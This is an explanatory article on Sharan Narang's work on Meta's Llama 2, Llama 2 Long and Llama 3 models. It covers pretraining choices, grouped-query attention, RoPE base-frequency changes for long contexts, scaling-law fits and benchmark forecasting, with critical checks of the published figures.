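# Sharan Narang's work on Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models

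## Narang's role at Meta and the pretraining of Llama 2 (2023)

Sharan Narang is a machine-learning researcher who helped lead the development of Llama 2, a family of large language models that Meta released in 2023. Large language models write text by predicting it one piece at a time. Meta let anyone download the Llama 2 models under a licence, while the makers of the best-known chatbots kept theirs on their own servers. Narang also co-wrote Meta's 2023 paper on models for long texts and worked on Llama 3, released in 2024.

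All of this was team work. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, sort the paper's 68 authors into four groups. Narang is one of six people under "Technical and Management Leadership", next to Sergey Edunov, Angela Fan, Melanie Kambadur, Aurelien Rodriguez and Robert Stojnic. Seven others, among them the first author Hugo Touvron, make up a separate group for "Science and Engineering Leadership". The list attaches no tasks to the names. It is good evidence that Narang helped run the project, and no evidence that any particular method in it was Narang's idea. The contributor list in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has no leadership category at all; Narang appears there as a core contributor, which means someone who worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project. (Kanika Narang, whom the Llama 3 team thanks in the acknowledgements, is a different person.)

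Before joining Meta, Narang worked on large models at Baidu and then at Google. At Baidu Research, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of data. They found that the error ε falls as a power law in the number of training examples m, ε(m) ≈ α·m^β, with β between −0.07 and −0.35 depending on the task. Better model designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper, so a team could use small runs to estimate how far more data would reduce the error. At Google, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the T5 paper, credited Narang with supplying data sets and preprocessing code, running early experiments and co-leading the release of the code. Narang and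 Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, announced a large Google model trained on 6,144 chips.

### Tokens, parameters and the two stages of training

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and splits every number into single digits. PaLM did the same, and Narang and Chowdhery suspected that this helped it with arithmetic. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, and the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion (70B).

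Training has two stages. During pretraining, by far the larger stage, the model learns to predict each next token in a huge collection of text. Engineers track the loss, which measures how bad those predictions are. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is all the training that follows. For Llama 2, it used sample answers and human judgements of which of two answers was better, with safety among the criteria. This produced a second set of models, called Llama 2-Chat.

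An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone may download. The term is narrower than "open source" because the developer can publish the parameters and keep the training data private, as Meta did with Llama 2.

Engineers measure pretraining compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. A rule of thumb puts the total at about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the largest Llama 2 model, that is 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or roughly 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

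### What changed from Llama 1

Thomas Scialom, who led Llama 2's post-training, told the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that the model had two predecessors at Meta. One was Llama 1, developed by a group in Meta's Paris office. The other was Galactica, a model for scientific text that Meta released two weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Scialom recalled that ChatGPT radically changed priorities at the large technology companies, and that building Meta's own chat model became one of its leadership's main goals.

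The team kept most of Llama 1's components and settings when pretraining Llama 2. The model is a standard transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models of the period. Touvron and colleagues list the differences from Llama 1: cleaner data in a new mix, more training data, a context window twice as long, and a more efficient form of attention in the larger models.

The new models trained on 2 trillion tokens, which Meta describes as 40 percent more than before. That figure fits the big models, since Llama 1's 33B and 65B versions had 1.4 trillion. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama 1 had only 1 trillion, so for the small sizes the amount of text doubled. (In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta gives Llama 2's total as 1.8 trillion.)

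Touvron and colleagues disclose little about where the training text came from beyond "publicly available sources". They excluded data from Meta's products and from certain sites that hold a lot of personal information about private individuals. They gave extra weight to the most factual sources, hoping to increase the model's knowledge and reduce made-up answers. They kept toxic text in, partly so that the base models would remain usable for tasks such as detecting hate speech. A language detector classed 89.7 percent of the text as English and could not identify the language of another 8.4 percent, some of which was program code. German, the next most common language, made up 0.17 percent. The team therefore warned that the models might not be suitable for languages other than English.

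Each training step processed about 4 million tokens, so the full run took about 500,000 steps. Training all four sizes (7B, 13B, 34B and 70B) took 3.3 million GPU hours on Nvidia A100 chips. The 70B model took 1.7 million of those hours, or about 36 days on a cluster of 2,000 chips. Meta estimated the emissions at 539 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent and said it had offset them all, though the estimate leaves out cooling, networking and chip manufacturing. Meta did not release the 34B model, which used over a million GPU hours, because the team had run out of time for safety testing.

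The loss was still falling at every model size after 2 trillion tokens, so more text would have improved the models, but Meta stopped at a point it considered a good trade between performance and cost. This was already a long training run for the smaller models by the standards of the time. A training run is compute-optimal when it splits a fixed computing budget between model size and training tokens so as to reach the lowest loss. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study put the best split at around 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 2 70B was fairly close to that, at about 29 tokens per parameter, while the 7B model had about 286.

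Scialom told Latent Space that the compute-optimal recipe is right for a developer who wants the best possible score from one training budget. Once people start using the model, however, a bigger model needs more compute for every answer, while longer training doesn't add to that compute. A model for very many users should therefore be smaller and train for longer than the recipe recommends. Scialom called ignoring this the "Chinchilla trap", which Meta had already avoided with Llama 1. The choice of 70B for the largest Llama 2 model was partly accidental. Scialom connected it with the project's origins in an attempt to reproduce Chinchilla, which was also a 70B model.

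The context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, grew from 2,048 to 4,096. Touvron and colleagues tested the change by training two otherwise identical models on 150 billion tokens each, one with the short window and one with the long. The score rose from 0.21 to 17.26 on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories, and from 0.71 to 18.52 on Qasper, which asks about scientific papers. Scores that close to zero suggest that the short-window model could hardly attempt the tasks, and that the gains came from texts that fit only in the longer window. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test where guessing among the four options gets 25 percent, the score rose from 26.1 to 29.6 percent. The longer window barely changed results on ordinary short tasks in either direction.

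### Grouped-query attention

It did require more memory. A transformer handles context through attention. For each new token, the model computes a query, a list of numbers that it compares with a key for every earlier token. It then blends the earlier tokens' values (further lists of numbers), weighted by how well their keys match the query. Many such comparisons run in parallel in separate "heads". Since the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, the software caches them instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with each token of text and with each user the machine serves at the same time.

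The arithmetic for the 70B model shows the scale of the problem. It has 80 layers with 64 heads each, every key or value holds 128 numbers, and a number at 16-bit precision takes up 2 bytes. If each head kept its own keys and values, the cache for a single full context would come to

2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 10.7 GB,

where the first 2 stands for keys plus values. Under grouped-query attention, which Joshua Ainslie and colleagues proposed in 2023, the 64 query heads share keys and values in groups of eight. Only 8 key-value heads remain, and the same cache shrinks to about 1.3 GB. Eight full-length conversations then fit where one did before.

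Multi-query attention, an older and more radical variant, has all heads share one set of keys and values. In theory, this shrinks the cache by a further factor of eight. Meta passed it over because the team planned to run its largest models on servers with eight GPUs, dividing the heads among them. With eight key-value heads, each GPU gets one. A single key-value head can't be divided this way, and the simplest remedy is to copy it onto all eight GPUs, which makes the total cache as big as under grouped-query attention.

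Touvron and colleagues also tested how the sharing affected quality by training three 30B models, one per type of attention, on 150 billion tokens each. They enlarged other layers in the grouped-query and multi-query models to keep the parameter counts about equal. Grouped-query attention did about as well as full attention on most tasks and better than multi-query attention on average. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the scores were 75.4 for grouped-query, 75.1 for full and 74.5 for multi-query attention. The evidence is weaker on hard tasks, because models with so little training could hardly do them. All three scored between 26 and 28 percent on a four-option exam. The gain in speed is clearer. With contexts of about 2,000 tokens, the full-attention model ran out of memory at 128 simultaneous requests, while the other two kept running. Meta used grouped-query attention in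 the 34B and 70B models and kept full attention in the 7B and 13B models.

### How good the models were in 2023

Compared with Llama 1, the gain was largest where the extra text was largest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, the 7B model went from 35.1 to 45.3 percent. The biggest model went from 63.4 to 68.9. Llama 2 70B beat every open-weight model in Meta's comparison, and against closed models the picture was mixed:

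| Benchmark | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 | 69.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.8 | 57.1 | 92.0 | 56.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.9 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 26.2 |

The Llama 2 scores are for the base model. The OpenAI and Google scores are the companies' own published figures, so small differences between columns mean little. On general knowledge and simple mathematics, Llama 2 had caught up with GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. It also matched PaLM, which Narang had helped announce fifteen months earlier and which had about eight times as many parameters. Llama 2 was far behind both OpenAI models in programming, but that score counts only first attempts. Given 100 tries at each HumanEval problem, Llama 2 70B produced at least one working solution for 89 percent of them.

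The paper's summary table gives the wrong mathematics scores for the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The scores are meant to average GSM8K with a harder test, MATH, but for these two models the table shows the GSM8K results alone, 14.6 and 28.7. The correct averages are about 8.6 and 16.3. The error makes the 13B model falsely appear better at mathematics than the 34B model.

All of these scores were soon outdated. In July 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reported that a post-trained Meta model with only 8 billion parameters scored 69.4 on MMLU.

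Benchmarks of this kind are a poor measure of how pleasant or useful a chatbot is, so Meta also had people compare Llama 2-Chat 70B with ChatGPT. Both models answered the same set of just over 4,000 prompts, roughly half of which were multi-turn conversations. Three raters compared each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which, and marked on a seven-point scale which one was better, meaning helpful while also safe and honest. Llama 2-Chat won 36 percent of the comparisons, tied 31.5 percent and lost the remaining 32.5 percent. Touvron and colleagues concluded that the two models were on par.

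That conclusion applies to a narrower range of uses than it seems to. The team says the prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, although one of the printed examples is an arithmetic question about jelly beans. The base model trailed GPT-3.5 by 18 points in programming, so a test with a normal share of coding requests would probably have favoured ChatGPT. The raters also agreed with one another only moderately. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 depending on the pair of models, and the close comparison with ChatGPT was toward the bottom of that range. With that much disagreement, a lead of 3.5 points is weak evidence. Raters were also sometimes influenced by style, preferring Llama 2-Chat's wording on factual questions that both models had answered correctly.

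The test's set-up mattered more than the margin. In the main test, both models received the same system prompt, a standing instruction placed ahead of the conversation, which Meta had written for Llama 2-Chat. When the team repeated the comparison without a system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose from 36 percent, Meta's headline figure, to 44 percent, and to nearly 49 percent on single-turn prompts.

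## Extending the models to longer texts (2023 to 2024)

Llama 2's context window of 4,096 tokens holds about 13,000 characters of English, which is too little for most contracts or scientific papers. In September 2023, *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Llama 2 Long, with a window of as many as 32,768 tokens. The Meta team built it by continuing to pretrain the finished Llama 2 base models on longer sequences. Narang is fourteenth of the 21 authors, who did not list their individual tasks.

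Xiong and colleagues asked their early models to repeat the first sentence of increasingly long inputs. With Llama 2's design unchanged, the models could not retrieve the sentence from more than about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens back, even after extensive training on long sequences. The team suspected that the cause was the way Llama 2 marks each token's position.

### Rotary position encoding

The comparison of queries with keys takes no account, by itself, of where the tokens stand. Llama models add that information with rotary position encoding, or RoPE. The software splits the d = 128 numbers of each query and key into 64 pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it around the origin. For a token at position t, pair j turns by

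t × b^(−2j/d) radians, with j running from 0 to 63.

The number b is called the base, or base frequency, and Llama 2 sets it to 10,000. When the model compares a query at position m with a key at position n, only the difference between the two rotations matters, so the score depends on the distance m − n.

At base 10,000, the middle pair (j = 32) turns by 10,000^(−1/2), or a hundredth of a radian, per token, so it completes a full circle of 2π radians about every 628 tokens. Xiong and colleagues raised the base to 500,000, which lengthened the same pair's full turn to about 4,440 tokens.

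Slower turning helps distant tokens that match the query keep a high score. If a query and a key point the same way, pair j contributes an amount proportional to cos((m − n) × b^(−2j/d)). At short distances most of these cosines are close to 1. As the distance grows, more of them spread out between −1 and 1 and cancel, so even a well-matching token gets a low score. With base 10,000, nine of the 64 pairs have turned by less than a quarter circle after 4,096 tokens, and none has after 32,768. With base 500,000, fifteen pairs are still within a quarter circle at 32,768 tokens.

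*Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) gives a second explanation, which is that pairs that never complete a turn during training reach unfamiliar angles on longer texts. In Llama 2, 18 of the 64 pairs need more than 4,096 tokens to complete a turn. The new base slows each of them by more than a factor of eight, so their angles at 32,768 tokens stay within the range covered by the original training. Both explanations therefore support the same change here. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) supports the decay explanation, arguing that unfamiliar angles can't fully account for how well models handle long texts, and derives a minimum base for each context length.

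The main alternative at the time was position interpolation, which Shouyuan Chen and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier. It squeezes the position numbers, so that in an eightfold extension token 32,768 is treated as if it stood at position 4,096. That slows every pair equally, including the fast ones that best separate neighbouring tokens. Raising the base leaves the fastest pair alone and slows the slowest one about 47 times:

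| Pair | Tokens per turn, base 10,000 | With eightfold interpolation | With base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| j = 0 (fastest) | 6.3 | 50 | 6.3 |
| j = 16 | 63 | 503 | 167 |
| j = 32 | 628 | 5,027 | 4,443 |
| j = 48 | 6,283 | 50,265 | 118,000 |
| j = 63 (slowest) | 54,400 | 435,000 | 2,560,000 |

*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* describes a trade-off in which interpolation widens the usable range but reduces resolution. Xiong and colleagues estimated the loss of resolution from the angle between the encodings of two neighbouring positions. Their measure is about 1/ln b for plain RoPE, where b is the base, and interpolation multiplies it by the squeezing factor. It is 0.076 for base 500,000 and 0.027 for a fourfold interpolation. The same formula gives 0.014 for the eightfold interpolation in the table.

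To compare the methods, the team trained versions of the 7B model on 80 billion more tokens each, in sequences of 32,768. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, was nearly the same for interpolation and the higher base. On books it was 6.34 with interpolation and 6.32 with the higher base, compared with 6.55 with unchanged RoPE. But on the first-sentence test, only the model with the higher base kept up its performance over the full 32,768 tokens. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* similarly describes a model with an unsuitable base that kept its perplexity low but lost the ability to retrieve distant information.

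Xiong and colleagues credit users of the Reddit forum LocalLLaMA, and Baptiste Rozière and colleagues, with suggesting the higher base at about the same time as the Meta team.

### What the longer training bought

The team trained each model on another 400 billion tokens, a fifth of the number used to pretrain Llama 2. The 7B and 13B models trained on sequences of 32,768 tokens, and the 34B and 70B models on sequences of 16,384. Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the sequence length. But in a model as wide as the 70B, attention becomes the bottleneck only beyond 49,152 tokens. Lengthening the sequences from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens slowed training by about 17 percent, and the team saw no need for sparse attention, which saves compute by skipping some of the comparisons.

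The 70B model's score on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on long texts, rose from 53.0 to 79.7. Its scores on short tasks also rose, from 68.9 to 71.7 on MMLU and from 56.8 to 65.4 on GSM8K. Xiong and colleagues attributed the short-task gains to the additional compute and the new data. They did not train a control model on the same extra text in short sequences, so the gains are not evidence that training on long sequences improves performance on short tasks.

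They also fitted a scaling law for context length. For a model given c tokens of context, the loss follows

L(c) = (α/c)^β + γ,

where α, β and γ are constants fitted separately for each model size. The constant γ is a floor that no amount of context removes, and (α/c)^β is the reducible part. Doubling c multiplies the reducible part by 2^(−β), which is about 0.7 for the 70B model. Three doublings, from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, therefore leave 0.7³, or about a third of it. The first doubling removes 30 percent of the original reducible loss, the second 21 percent and the third 15 percent, while each needs twice as many extra tokens as the one before. Larger models had a higher β and so gained more from each doubling. The law describes prediction error only, and the experiments with the base had already shown how little that reveals about retrieval.

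### Data quality and the timing of long sequences

Long documents are scarce, so it matters how many of them the training needs. Xiong and colleagues continued training the 7B model on four data mixes and measured the improvement over Llama 2. On QuALITY, the relative gain was 75.5 percent with their new mix, which had added long texts, and 60.3 percent with Llama 2's old mix. Removing most of the long texts from the old mix raised the gain to 67.1 percent, and giving them extra weight raised it to 65.0 percent. A larger share of long texts brought no consistent benefit on QuALITY or the other three tests, though results on QMSum (summaries of meetings) were worse when the team removed the long texts.

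The team concluded that the quality of the new data mattered more than the length of the documents. They inferred the importance of quality by elimination, because no experiment varied quality while holding everything else fixed. Outsiders cannot check this inference because Meta did not describe the new data in enough detail. The claim about length has better support, since a model can learn to use a long window from sequences made up mostly of short documents.

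A further experiment tested when to introduce the long sequences. The team trained 7B models from scratch on equal numbers of tokens, one with sequences of 32,768 throughout and three that began at 4,096 and switched later:

| Switch to 32,768 tokens | Compute saved | NarrativeQA | Qasper | QuALITY | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | – | 18.5 | 28.6 | 37.9 | 11.46 |
| After 20% of training | 10% | 20.0 | 28.1 | 38.8 | 12.09 |
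| After 40% | 20% | 20.1 | 27.0 | 37.4 | 12.44 |
| After 80% | 40% | 18.5 | 25.0 | 38.3 | 11.00 |

Xiong and colleagues wrote that starting with short sequences saves around 40 percent of the compute with "almost no loss" in performance. The saving is real, and the claim about performance holds for perplexity, where all three switched models did slightly better than the one trained on long sequences throughout, and for two of the four tasks. But the score on Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, fell with every delay in the switch and ended 3.6 points down, a loss of about an eighth. Llama 2 Long itself switched after 2 trillion of 2.4 trillion tokens, or 83 percent, so the last row of the table is the closest match to Meta's recipe.

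### The chat model and its safety check

For the chat version, the team avoided paying people to annotate long documents. It had Llama 2-Chat write questions and answers about short chunks of long documents, then trained the new model to answer the questions when given the whole document. It mixed these examples with the short ones from Llama 2-Chat. Training the model to predict only the answers gave a QuALITY score of 59.3, below the 71.4 from the short examples alone. Training it to predict the text of the long documents as well raised the score to 77.3.

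On ZeroSCROLLS, a set of ten long-text tasks, the 70B Llama 2 Long chat model averaged 37.7, compared with 36.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-16k and 41.7 for GPT-4, which had a window of only 8,000 tokens. Llama 2 Long beat GPT-3.5 on seven of the ten tasks, but the two models' averages are identical when QuALITY, a question-answering test, is excluded. Llama 2 Long scored 82.6 on QuALITY and GPT-3.5 scored 72.0. Llama 2 Long's synthetic training examples were all questions and answers, which may explain why it did best on that test.

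Xiong and colleagues tested the model's safety on only three standard benchmarks and found it about as safe as Llama 2-Chat. Toxic output stayed near zero, and a measure of bias barely changed. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful and informative answers fell from 64.14 to 60.95 percent, though with 817 questions a drop of that size could be chance. The larger problem is that all three benchmarks use short prompts, so they show little about the risks specific to long ones.

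The team tested long prompts in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. They gave the model long conversations and other long texts, followed by requests about subjects such as terrorism, self-harm and discrimination. After inspecting the answers by hand, they reported no significant risks compared with Llama 2-Chat. They did not publish the number of prompts or the share that drew answers breaking the safety guidelines, so readers cannot tell how large a difference the team would have noticed.

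### What Llama 3 reused

Meta used the higher base in Llama 3 from the start of pretraining. The Llama 3 team set it to 500,000, citing Xiong and colleagues, who had shown that this value worked for up to 32,768 tokens. The team used it with a window four times as long, 128K (131,072) tokens.

Llama 3 also followed the short-first schedule. After its main training run on sequences of up to 8K tokens, the largest model, 405B, was trained on longer sequences in six stages, reaching 128K after about 800 billion more tokens. Before each increase, the model's scores on short tasks had to recover completely, and it had to find every "needle", a piece of information hidden in a long document, at the current length. The first test guards against the damage that training on longer sequences can do to ordinary performance. The second is easy to pass. Xiong and colleagues had called a similar exercise,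 retrieving a hidden passkey, overly simple after every variant except unchanged RoPE got a perfect score.

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues had produced a decent long-text chat model using only short examples in post-training, but the Llama 3 team found that this approach undid much of what their model had learned about long texts. Mixing in 0.1 percent of synthetic long examples fixed the problem. These examples averaged about 38,000 tokens, so they made up roughly 5 percent of the text in that stage. Earlier versions of Llama 3 generated them, and they consisted of questions about long documents, summaries of summaries, and exercises in reconstructing a missing file from a body of code.

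The finished models found a single needle hidden in the text every time, at every length up to 128K tokens. On questions about whole novels from the InfiniteBench benchmark, the 405B model scored 30.5, against 19.1 for GPT-4o and 15.7 for GPT-4. The smaller 70B model scored higher, at 36.7. The 405B model also scored 95.2 percent on the QuALITY part of ZeroSCROLLS, level with GPT-4. However, the reported margin of error of 9.1 points implies a test of only about 21 questions, so one more mistake would have put it level with the 70B model.

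### Costs and limits found since

Passing a needle test does not guarantee that a model can solve problems well in a long context. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave the 8B Llama 3 model with the 128K window 1,000 exam problems from MMLU, padded with irrelevant text to 30,000 tokens. The model could recite 970 of them word for word, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2 percent. Accuracy also dropped when the padding was blank space, and even when the researchers blocked attention to the padding. The effect varied greatly between models. With blank padding, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks. Having a model first recite the relevant passage, and then solve the problem from that shorter text, recovered some of the loss.

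Du, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, prove that raising the base helps attention tell different tokens apart but makes it worse at telling positions apart. The 2023 formula already suggested this, since its measure of resolution falls from 0.109 to 0.076 when the base rises from 10,000 to 500,000. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, derive a context length beyond which a given comparison in a single attention head can't remain reliable for both tokens and positions. They raised the 8B Llama 3 model's accuracy by up to 25 points by adjusting the strength of the fast-turning pairs, without retraining. Developers still use the 2023 method. *SpectralShift* (2026), for example, sets the base to 1,000,000 for a 32K window and 10,000,000 for 64K.

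Training on long sequences can also weaken what a model learns. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained small models with Llama 2's architecture on the same 10 billion tokens of books, changing only the context window. Scores on short knowledge and language tests peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and then declined. The researchers attribute this to models storing fewer facts in their parameters when those facts are already in the window. Their largest model had 750 million parameters, about a tenth of the smallest Llama 2, so the best window for large models may be quite different. Meta used short sequences for most of the training, which should avoid much of this decline. It may not avoid all of it, since the long-window versions of two released model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, score below their short-window versions.

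Context windows have kept growing, and the 2023 reasoning for keeping full attention no longer applies at today's lengths. In December 2026, Subquadratic released a model with a window of 4 million tokens, about 80 times the length at which attention would have become the bottleneck in Llama 2 70B. According to Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), sparse attention keeps the compute per token constant at any length. The model scores 92.6 percent at the full 4 million tokens on RULER, which mostly tests retrieval, and 68 percent on LongBench V2, which requires more reasoning.

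## Pretraining Llama 3 and predicting its scores (2024)

Meta released the first Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in April 2024. In July it added updated versions of both and a model with 405 billion. The July models are officially Llama 3.1, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* calls them all Llama 3. The compute budget for the 405B model was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and the team had to choose the model's size before training it. It based the choice on results from small models, much as Narang and colleagues at Baidu had used small training runs in 2017 to estimate the value of more data.

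The team chose a series of budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs and trained models of several sizes at each one, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. Under a fixed budget, a larger model sees fewer tokens. If the model is too large, it learns from too little text, and if it is too small, it can't make full use of the text it gets. The loss therefore traces a U-shaped curve. The team fitted a parabola to each curve and took the lowest point as the compute-optimal model for that budget. It then fitted a power law through the lowest points:

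N*(C) = A × C^α,

where C is the compute budget and N* is the best number of training tokens. Dividing C by 6N* then gives the best model size. The team gives α as 0.53 and A as 0.29, and reports that the formula leads to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens at the full budget. It settled on 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

The printed constants give about 10.5 trillion tokens instead of the stated 16.55 trillion, and imply a model of about 600 billion parameters. Raising the exponent from 0.53 to about 0.538 gives the stated figure. C is so large that this 0.008 increase multiplies the answer by 1.6, so two decimal places are too few. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite Meta's exponent as 0.537 in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* and got 0.5368 when they refitted the data, so the printed 0.53 looks truncated.

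Multiplying 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵, which matches the reported compute figure. That is 45 times the figure for Llama 2 70B. Meta's "almost 50×" is consistent with its lower count of 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2.

### Was 405B the right size?

The largest experimental budget was 10²² FLOPs, so the team extrapolated by a factor of 3,800. Meta's exponent of 0.537 is above 0.5, so the best number of tokens per parameter rises with the budget, from about 21 at 10²² FLOPs to 41 for the 402B model. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), had recommended larger models trained on less text. For about 10²⁵ FLOPs, it put the optimum at 280 billion parameters and 6.8 trillion tokens, while Meta's formula gives a little over 200 billion parameters and roughly 8 trillion tokens.

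Czech and colleagues argue that Meta should have built a bigger model. They read the individual data points off Meta's published chart and fitted the whole loss surface at once:

L(P, T) = E + a/P^p + b/T^q,

where P is the number of parameters, T is the number of tokens, E is a floor that no amount of training removes, and a, b, p and q are constants. Measured against this fit, the parabola method overestimates the best number of tokens at Meta's budget by about 60 percent. The optimum would then be around 10 trillion tokens and 600 billion parameters, which happens to be close to what the truncated constants give.

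Czech and colleagues trace the error to two weaknesses of the parabola method. The real curve is lopsided unless p and q are equal, so the lowest point of a fitted parabola falls slightly to one side of the true minimum. At some of Meta's budgets, the trained models also lay mostly on one side of the minimum, and the size of this offset varied between budgets. This distorts the exponent, and the resulting error grows as the fit is extrapolated further. Once they removed the off-centre points and the curves with no clear minimum, the two methods nearly agreed.

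Czech and colleagues estimate that the mistake, if it was one, wasted 6.5 percent of the compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The Llama 3 team had noticed that the curves flatten around the minimum as budgets grow, and concluded that the exact size mattered little. The estimate supports that conclusion, since a 60 percent error wasted so little compute. Meta also got a model that is cheaper to run than a 600B one. The estimate depends on the loss formula holding at 3,800 times the largest budget in the data, which nobody has tested.

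### Why the 8B model trained for so long

Meta trained its smaller models on far more tokens than the compute-optimal amount. With the exponent at 0.537, the formula gives an optimum of about 170 billion tokens for an 8B model, a figure that requires no extrapolation because it is within the range of the experiments. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 80 times as many. The same compute (7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs) could have trained a compute-optimal model of about 64 billion parameters on 1.9 trillion tokens, which is close to the size and token count of Llama 2 70B.

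According to the formula, the larger model would have reached a lower loss, but it would need about eight times as much compute for every token it generates. Scialom described this trade-off for Llama 2, and *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) cites both generations as examples of it. The smaller model seems to have been only modestly worse. The base version of Llama 3 8B scored 66.7 on MMLU, compared with 68.9 for Llama 2 70B, which used slightly more training compute. Better data helped Llama 3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

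### Forecasting benchmark scores

The loss is a poor guide to whether a model can pass an exam, so the team also tried to forecast benchmark results before the main run. Accuracy is hard to extrapolate from small models because many of them still score near chance. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), on which Narang is seventh of eight authors, Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with the Llama 2 7B architecture on 210 billion tokens each. The models averaged 25.9 percent on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25 percent. A 13B model's accuracy jumped at around 800 billion tokens.

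Meta therefore forecast accuracy in two steps, using the log-likelihood of the correct answer, a measure of how much probability the model assigns to that answer. Log-likelihood can improve while accuracy is still at chance. The team first fit a straight line from training compute to log-likelihood, using only the small models. It then fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, from log-likelihood to accuracy, using both the small models and the finished Llama 2 models, which had been trained with far more compute.

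Madaan and colleagues' results favored such continuous measures. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the average score of their ten models was 46 times the random variation between them when scored by right answers, and 382 times when scored by probabilities. MMLU was an exception, because the 13B model's probability for the right answer jumped at the same time as its accuracy. Having the models rate the text of each answer instead of its letter helped there. The ten 7B models then averaged 37.5 percent and improved steadily throughout training.

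ARC Challenge is also the benchmark on which Meta showed its method. The forecast extrapolated over almost four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the 405B model. This was a fairly easy case, however, because the base model scored 96.1 percent, and near the top of a sigmoid even a sizeable error in the log-likelihood barely changes the predicted accuracy. A sigmoid running from 0 to 100 percent is about six and a half times as steep at 50 percent as at 96. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a test of a similar two-step forecast on other models, elsewhere on the curve, in which the sigmoid fitted well but small errors in the first step spoiled the predicted accuracy.

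Other benchmarks do not necessarily behave like ARC. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with pretraining loss on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, changed direction, got worse or jumped upward. Results also depended on the experimental set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's. The data for the 46 tasks came from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). Despite its title, that paper reports that single tasks can be difficult to predict, though the average error over many tasks is predictable to within one percentage point for a 6.9B model.

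Lourie and colleagues looked for a simple relationship between benchmark scores and general pretraining loss, and counted sudden S-shaped gains as irregular. Meta used the likelihood of each benchmark's correct answers and expected an S shape, so the 39 percent is not a failure rate for its method. Another finding is more of a problem for Meta. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that pretraining loss tracks ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, but Meta's second step combined its new models with Llama 2 models, which had learned from different data with a different tokenizer.

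Researchers at Apple replied to the pessimists that benchmark scores are predictable if one leaves out the middle step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted

−log Q = A/C^α

to results from 130 training runs. Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and A and α are constants for each benchmark (unrelated to those in Meta's formula). With fits on budgets of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, they predicted the scores of models trained with as much as 6.7 times more compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K. Two-step forecasts on the same data did worse, which Krajewski and colleagues attribute to the errors of the two steps compounding.

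These experiments extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, so they can't settle whether Meta's approach works over the factor of 3,800 that Meta needed. The evidence that it does is still one successful forecast, on a benchmark where the model scored close to the maximum.

### The data and the architecture

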